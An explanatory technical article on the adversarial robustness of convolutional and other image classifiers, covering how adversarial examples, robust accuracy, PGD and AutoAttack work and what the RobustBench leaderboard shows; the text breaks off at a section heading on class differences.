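# Adversarial robustness of convolutional neural networks and other image classifiers: what benchmarks measure and what they miss

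## What an adversarial example is and how robust accuracy is defined

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct answers even when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. Researchers have studied it mainly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list, and especially in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the design that became dominant in computer vision after 2012. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For pictures, the limits are usually tight enough that a person comparing the original with the altered copy sees no difference.

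Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network of the time, classified correctly, and added to each one a faint, specially computed pattern that made the network label it "ostrich". Spammers had long fooled simple text filters by inserting innocent words, but it was surprising that such small changes could fool networks that were otherwise so accurate.

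Small changes to an image can still fool a classifier. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The network classified 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 parts in 255.

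### Images, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why quantities like 8/255 appear. That one equals eight steps on the file's scale. The vector x denotes the whole list.

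The classifier turns x into one raw score, called a logit, for each class (ten for CIFAR-10) and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is smaller when the correct label y gets a higher probability.

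The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes when one of the image's 3,072 values increases slightly and the others stay fixed, with one rate for each value. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the gradient with respect to the weights, which is used in training. Anyone with the software to train a network therefore has most of what they need to attack one.

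A convolutional network is defined by how its layers share weights. In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it everywhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two patch, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The network classified 99.2% of the unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a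 0-to-1 scale. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't depend on convolution, so the same test applies to any program that maps images to labels.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm bound, epsilon (ε), is the largest size allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main leaderboard, set ε at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10.

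The l-infinity bound lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8/255. The l2 bound limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a single value by as much as 0.5 or every value equally by only about 0.009.

A norm bound is one part of the threat model. The rest, by the convention that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most submit images and see the scores, or perhaps only the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on another model and tries it on the target. The taxonomy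 from the American standards body, NIST (2025), classes all of these as evasion, meaning attacks on a finished classifier. Poisoning, which corrupts the training data, is a separate problem, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a defence against one may not protect against the other.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a threat model should not cap the attacker's computing time, for instance at a few thousand attack steps. Such a cap is not meaningful, because a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

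Researchers use a norm to measure the size of a change to an image mostly because it is easy to state and compute with, though it is a crude measure. Croce and colleagues adopted thresholds that the field had chosen so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside the bound. But the bound also excludes many harmless changes. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel can produce a large δ even though the picture looks identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the set of allowed changes as a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

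With the threat model fixed, the two standard numbers follow. If f(x) is the predicted class,

clean accuracy = share of test images with f(x) = y

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second line counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right for every allowed δ, so a single δ that causes an error is enough to make the image count as wrong. Because δ = 0 is allowed, an image that the classifier already gets wrong also counts as wrong, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. There are far too many possible δ to try them all. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values in an image can take up to 17 values, which gives up to 17^3,072 combinations, a number with about 3,780 digits.

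Papers on robust models report these two numbers together, so readers can see how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 186 models trained for robustness with the best ordinary models and found that even the ten most robust had clean accuracy 6 to 21 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the norm.

Each image has some smallest change that would flip its label, which Szegedy and colleagues set out to find. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which this smallest change is larger than ε. Two models can tie at 8/255 and differ a good deal at 4/255, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the whole curve as ε grows. Because robust accuracy is an average, it also doesn't show how weak the weakest cases are. A model with 90% robust accuracy may fail on the other 10% only at the full bound or at a small fraction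 of it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this point in arguing for audits that search for the worst cases.

### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the phenomenon with simple arithmetic. A very simple classifier, for example, might multiply each of 3,072 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

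Moving one input by 8/255 shifts the total by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. But an attacker who can read the sign of every weight can lower each input with a positive weight and raise each input with a negative one. All 3,072 shifts then reduce the total, which falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. A picture that scored +0.5 for "cat", a fairly comfortable margin, now scores −0.46.

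Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down, the shifts mostly cancel, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than with the number itself. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the typical movement is 55 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The attacker's pattern is therefore about 55 times as effective as noise that looks no different to the eye. This factor grows with image size and is about 388 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in larger datasets.

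Experiments on real networks show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel that reduced a small digit classifier's accuracy to 0%. With random noise more than fifteen times as strong, the classifier still got about half the digits right, even though they were hardly readable. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise during training as a defense, but their network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, much as it had without the noise.

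The sum above may not explain the failures of deep networks. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces joined at boundaries, and if the linear account were right, an image and its adversarial copy should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them on different pieces, with more boundaries along the attack direction than along random ones. The account is exact for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it is more useful as an intuition than as a causal explanation.

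Salvatore and colleagues offer an alternative, geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They estimated that the set of all inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence extends through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space, whereas natural photographs of one class vary along only 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image in it, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the set's dimension was lower, but this correlation does not establish which of the two drives the other.

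### Finding the change: one step, then many

A deep network has no single list of weights whose signs the attacker could copy. It does have a gradient at each image, which plays the same part locally. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

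For a two-class linear classifier, this is exactly the worst possible change. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the initial direction may be wrong by the end of the step. The usual remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), where "descent" refers to decreasing the negative of the loss. In the l-infinity case, it works as follows.

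1. Start from the image plus a random change inside the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then perhaps begin again from a new random start.

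Each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π pulls the result back into the permitted range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 during training, within a bound of 8/255. Eight such steps are enough to move a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other.

This climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss inside the bound. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found that the end points lay far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence from the networks they tested made this conjecture reasonable, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods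 seldom find.

### Training against the attack

The same search can serve the defender. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change to an image, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, a training program uses PGD to attack each image in a batch against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. Each batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies ignoring the attacker's reaction within a single update if the inner search finds the true maximum and the loss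 is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the one-step attack on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits, and cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with large bounds, a network trained this way can learn to handle the narrow set of examples that one step produces but have no resistance to PGD. They also found that network size matters. Their smallest networks gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for each training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal iteration.

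### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Evaluators cannot try every δ, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. If the attack finds a δ that causes a misclassification, the network is not robust on that image, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The results of Mądry and colleagues for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all at ε = 8/255, show how widely these estimates can vary.

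| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The table shows that the network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, though someone who had run only the last of these attacks might have called it almost immune. Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail gives a tighter upper bound than the best single attack, and Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting that figure. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench scores, works this way.

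Certified robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no permitted change alters the prediction, so the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified cannot exceed true robust accuracy. In the linear example, no change within the bound can move the total by more than 0.96, so a cat that scores +1.2 is safe, while one that scores +0.5 can be misclassified. The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal. For neural networks they generally differ, because computing the exact value is NP-hard even with a single layer and, in practice, infeasible for large models. Croce and colleagues left certificates off their leaderboard on the ground that certified values are often far below true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. A sound certificate does hold against any future attack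 within its bound, and a single working adversarial example there would show that the proof was wrong.

### When gradients mislead the attack

The upper bound on robust accuracy is loose when the attack misses adversarial examples, and some designs make the attack miss them without removing them. Suppose an engineer rounds every colour value to one of sixteen levels before the image reaches the network. A slight change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the network appears highly robust. Yet a change of 8/255 can still push many values over a rounding threshold, and an attacker who found the right combination would succeed as before.

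Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues traced it to operations with no usable gradient, such as rounding, to randomness that makes the gradient from one run unreliable for the next, and to long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

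Unreliable gradients tend to produce inconsistent results in an evaluation. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. A larger ε should never raise robust accuracy. With no bound, every attack should succeed; Mądry and colleagues point out that anyone who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn the whole picture a uniform grey. If random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, something is wrong with PGD's gradients. Passing all these checks does not prove that the gradients are reliable.

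Two repairs have become standard. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that have no usable slope. The attacker runs the model as it is, rounding included, to get the loss, but on the way back, when computing the gradient, replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in. If a preprocessing step g returns nearly the image it received, the identity function will do as the stand-in, and the rule becomes

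∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found it important to use the stand-in only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective, or useless, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different model from the one under attack.

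The second repair, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. If the model applies a random transformation t to each image, perhaps a resizing or some added noise, the attacker should aim at its average behaviour. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attacker draws several random transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each and averages them. Ten draws were enough against one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied. Defences that are both random and non-differentiable call for the two together. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the combined recipe: pass several copies of the image through the random preprocessing, average the network's scores over the copies, take the gradient of the loss at each processed copy, and average those gradients to get the step.

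Choosing among such repairs takes judgment, so evaluators speak of an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs for a particular defence after its details are final. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence whose developers had tested it with a nominally adaptive attack that was too weak. They had used BPDA but had not averaged properly over the randomness, and they had applied the stand-in to the whole preprocessing step when only part of it lacked a gradient. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. They also tested whether language models could write the attacks unaided. One agent using models from early 2025 broke 75% of defences in tidied-up teaching code and 13% of those in researchers' own code.

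## The RobustBench leaderboard and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is the most thorough test of a single defence, but it works poorly for a leaderboard because a network can rank lower just because its evaluator designed a better attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a fixed test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with every setting chosen in advance, so the evaluator supplies only the model, the test images and the norm bound.

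Croce and Hein blamed earlier overestimates of robustness on ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss, −log of the probability given to the correct label), and on the habit of testing only with PGD or a weaker attack. Each of AutoAttack's four attacks covers a weakness in the others.

| Attack | Uses | Budget per image | Failure it guards against |
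|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | gradients | 1 run of 100 steps | a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | vanishing cross-entropy gradients |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | a search that depends on one loss |
| Square Attack | scores only | 5,000 queries | gradients that carry no useful information |

An image that survives to the end has withstood up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random trials.

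### A step size that adjusts itself

Users of ordinary PGD have to choose the step size. Croce and Hein found that the best step size varied from one network to the next. They also found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer made little difference.

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other, and shrinks them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the previous check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found. The run therefore explores widely at first and refines later. Each move also includes a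 quarter of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from swinging back and forth.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same number of steps and restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was modest, with 54.00% of images still correctly classified under APGD and 54.84% under the most consistently strong PGD setting. The larger benefit is that APGD removes the need to search for that setting.

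### Why cross-entropy gradients can vanish

A good step size is no help when the gradient is zero. If p_i is the probability that the softmax assigns to class i and z_i is that class's logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

When the network assigns the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0. All the coefficients are then close to 0, however steeply the logits change with the image.

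Large logits alone can put a network in this state. Suppose the three highest logits for a picture of a cat are 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". The probability of "dog" is then e^−2, or about 0.14, times that of "cat". Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, attacked or not, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the ratio becomes e^−200, or about 10^−87, and the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold is about 10^−45. The computer therefore rounds the probability of "dog" to zero and that of "cat" to one. The gradient becomes exactly zero, as does its sign, so PGD stays where it started.

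Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would have made it the most robust network at the time. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before attacking, plain PGD gave a far lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness.

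Their remedy is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator measures how far the correct class's logit exceeds the largest other logit, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the logits' scale. For the cat above, DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and is positive only when it misclassifies it, so increasing DLR moves the attack directly towards an error.

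AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

DLR_t(x, y) = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, an attack aimed at the third-placed class would have the same numerator and denominator, so the loss would be −1 everywhere near the image. The program tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Aiming at single classes helped on 35 of 36 networks for colour photographs, in one case lowering the estimated robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

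### Searching without a loss, and without gradients

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point, then computes a small change that would reach that boundary. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. An untargeted version would need a gradient for every class at every step, which is practical with ten classes but not with a thousand. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version limited to nine target classes.

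Square Attack needs only the network's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and repeats this with squares that shrink over time. It is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks, but it is valuable when gradients are missing or unhelpful.

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at perturbation bounds of 8/255 or very slightly less, show that testing with a single attack can give a badly misleading estimate of robustness. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

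| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, large logits | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues, changed training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

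The network in the last row keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, so its output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than any method that used gradients. Targeted APGD on DLR was the most dependable component across all the networks tested. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four, whereas each of the others was behind by 59 points or more on at least one network.

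### One failure is enough

AutoAttack scores each image by its worst result across several attacks. For example, a network might classify nine of ten clean test images correctly and get image 10 wrong. One attack breaks images 1, 2 and 3, and another breaks images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves six images correct, a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they break five images, leaving only images 6 to 9 correct, so robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging the two results would give 60%, which understates how often an attacker who can try both methods succeeds.

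Combining the four attacks matters more when they break different images. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under all four was only 0.24 points lower than under the best single attack, so they were mostly breaking the same images. On another network, which had seemed robust under PGD, the two best attacks individually reduced accuracy to 33.61% and 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%. AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence and passes on only the images that are still classified correctly, which gives the same result in less time than running every attack on every image.

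Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one its developers had obtained using a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as definitive.

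### Which classifiers may enter

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. A fixed attack can be unreliable on models it doesn't suit, so Croce and colleagues restricted entry to classifiers on which they expected AutoAttack to work well. Entries must satisfy three rules.

1. Its gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This keeps out networks that round or otherwise quantise their input. The same rule excludes ordinary decision trees, whose output stays constant until some value crosses a threshold.
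2. It must give the same output every time it receives the same image. This keeps out classifiers that add random noise, resize the image at random or choose at random among several networks.
3. It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. This keeps out, for example, a system that searches for the closest image a generative model can produce and then classifies that image. It also keeps out models that adjust their own weights to each test image.

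RobustBench excludes each of these types of model for a different reason. Quantised inputs require a substitute gradient, and the choice of substitute depends on the model. An inner optimisation loop makes computing the gradient very resource-intensive or impossible. Randomness also makes robustness harder to define, because the same image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so "classified correctly under every permitted change" no longer has a clear meaning. Croce and Hein had adapted AutoAttack to random classifiers by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and this version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine of their tests. RobustBench still excluded random classifiers because averaging sometimes isn't enough.

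Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax them if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded models. A classifier's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is fragile, but anyone claiming robustness for a tree, a randomised network or a purification system must rely on a separate evaluation instead of the leaderboard's standard test.

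Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers can temporarily list an entry without weights, marked as unverified.

The tables list two robust accuracies for each network, the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any attack has produced, and rank networks by the second. The two rarely differ by more than about 0.1 points for ordinary adversarially trained networks. They can differ by several points for networks with unusual added components, and tailored attacks have lowered the rank of some of these. Another column flags AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable. The program raises the flag when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a search without gradients should find few adversarial examples that those attacks missed. Croce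 and colleagues introduced the flag because of the k-winners-take-all network discussed above.

### What the CIFAR-10 scores show

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust entries for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity bound of 8/255, along with one ordinary network for comparison. Most are variants of the WideResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers. The first number in a name such as WideResNet-94-16 is the depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider the layers are than those in a basic design.

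| Network and year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
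| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A model trained with Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training method classifies 44% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. The best entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies nearly 74% correctly, which leaves about 26% misclassified within a perturbation bound that was meant to be imperceptible.

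More training images account for much of the rise. The five WideResNet-70-16 entries share an architecture but range from 57.14% with CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images to 70.69% with synthetic ones, though other differences in training may explain part of that gap. Image quality also matters. The 2023 entry used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 entry with the most, but they came from a better diffusion model (a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to make a picture), and it scored 4.6 points higher. RobustBench doesn't mark synthetic images as extra data, presumably because the generator can be trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone.

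Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data to train them. In the 2020 work without extra images, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%. With 100 million synthetic images, a small 18-layer network reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who used scaling laws to balance network size against data, got 71.59% from a WideResNet-82-8 and 73.71% from the larger WideResNet-94-16.

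The training loss mattered most in the early years. In 2019, TRADES replaced the loss of Mądry and colleagues with one that rewards accuracy on clean images and penalizes the network when an attack changes its prediction. It scored 53.08%, nine points higher than the earlier loss with the same WideResNet-34-10. The new loss may not account for all of that gain. A 2020 entry that kept the original loss but stopped training before the network overfitted scored 53.42%, though on a network twice as wide. More recent losses have brought smaller improvements. A loss published in 2024 raised the score of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images from 67.31% to 67.73%.

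Many groups have trained a WideResNet-34-10 without extra images, which makes it a useful control. Its best score rose from 44.04% to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, and no later entry has beaten that. So better training methods alone produced 14 of the 30 points between the score of Mądry and colleagues and that of the current leader. The rest came with more data and larger networks, as did nearly all the progress since 2022.

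One of the lowest entries is a five-layer convolutional network trained for certified robustness. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The top entry's 73.71% has no such proof, so it is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy.

### Other tracks, and a leaderboard that has stopped moving

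The bound differs between tracks, so their scores are not directly comparable. The best results for the two CIFAR l-infinity tracks are from RobustBench's April 2026 tables, and those for the other two are from the project's list of models, maintained by Croce and colleagues.

| Track | Bound | Robust entries | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
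| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size and bound as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so each image is close to many more wrong classes. WideResNet-70-16 networks trained with 50 million synthetic images score 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. ImageNet scores are higher than CIFAR-100 scores partly because the bound is half as large. A transformer leads on ImageNet, about one point ahead of a convolutional network. Separate tracks measure accuracy on images with natural corruptions such as fog and blur, with no attacker involved.

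The leaderboard appears to have changed little, if at all, since the spring of 2026. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counts the same 98 entries for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, and dates the newest model to 2024. Activity had slowed well before then. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last update to the project's code as being from March.

The top entry on a RobustBench leaderboard is not always the best published result. Wang (2024) reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that a large transformer beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard doesn't include this model, and the highest AutoAttack score *VanillaBench* found there was 62.12%.

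### The price in clean accuracy

RobustBench does little to show how much clean accuracy a network lost by training for robustness. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of each robust model with that of an ordinary one, using several choices of ordinary model. The average loss in percentage points depends heavily on that choice.

| Track | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
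|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The first column shows how much accuracy an organisation would give up by choosing a robust model over the best one available. It is a poorer measure of the effect of robust training itself, because the best ordinary models often have a different architecture and may have learned from far more data. Comparing models with the same architecture removes part of that difference.

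However, the matches are often loose. Of the 184 robust models with a match, 94 have only a proxy, which is a related architecture with a published ordinary accuracy. The proxy for the WideResNet-70-16, which dominates the top of the CIFAR tables, is a WideResNet-40-8 with half the width and little more than half the depth. Dropping the proxies reduces the average loss on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points, but it leaves only ten models, which may not be typical of the other 28. Some of the study's figure captions disagree with its tables, and the numbers given here come from the tables.

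The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has shrunk, so averages over the whole leaderboard, which include many old entries, overstate the current loss. In the CIFAR-10 table, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, while the same architecture trained for robustness in 2023 with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44%, a loss of 2.3 points. This comparison slightly understates the loss, because the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images.

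Some entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one to recover clean accuracy. One mixture reaches 95.23% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 68.06% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher than that of the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 in the table, and its accuracy under attack is 2.6 points lower.

### Some classes are much easier to attack

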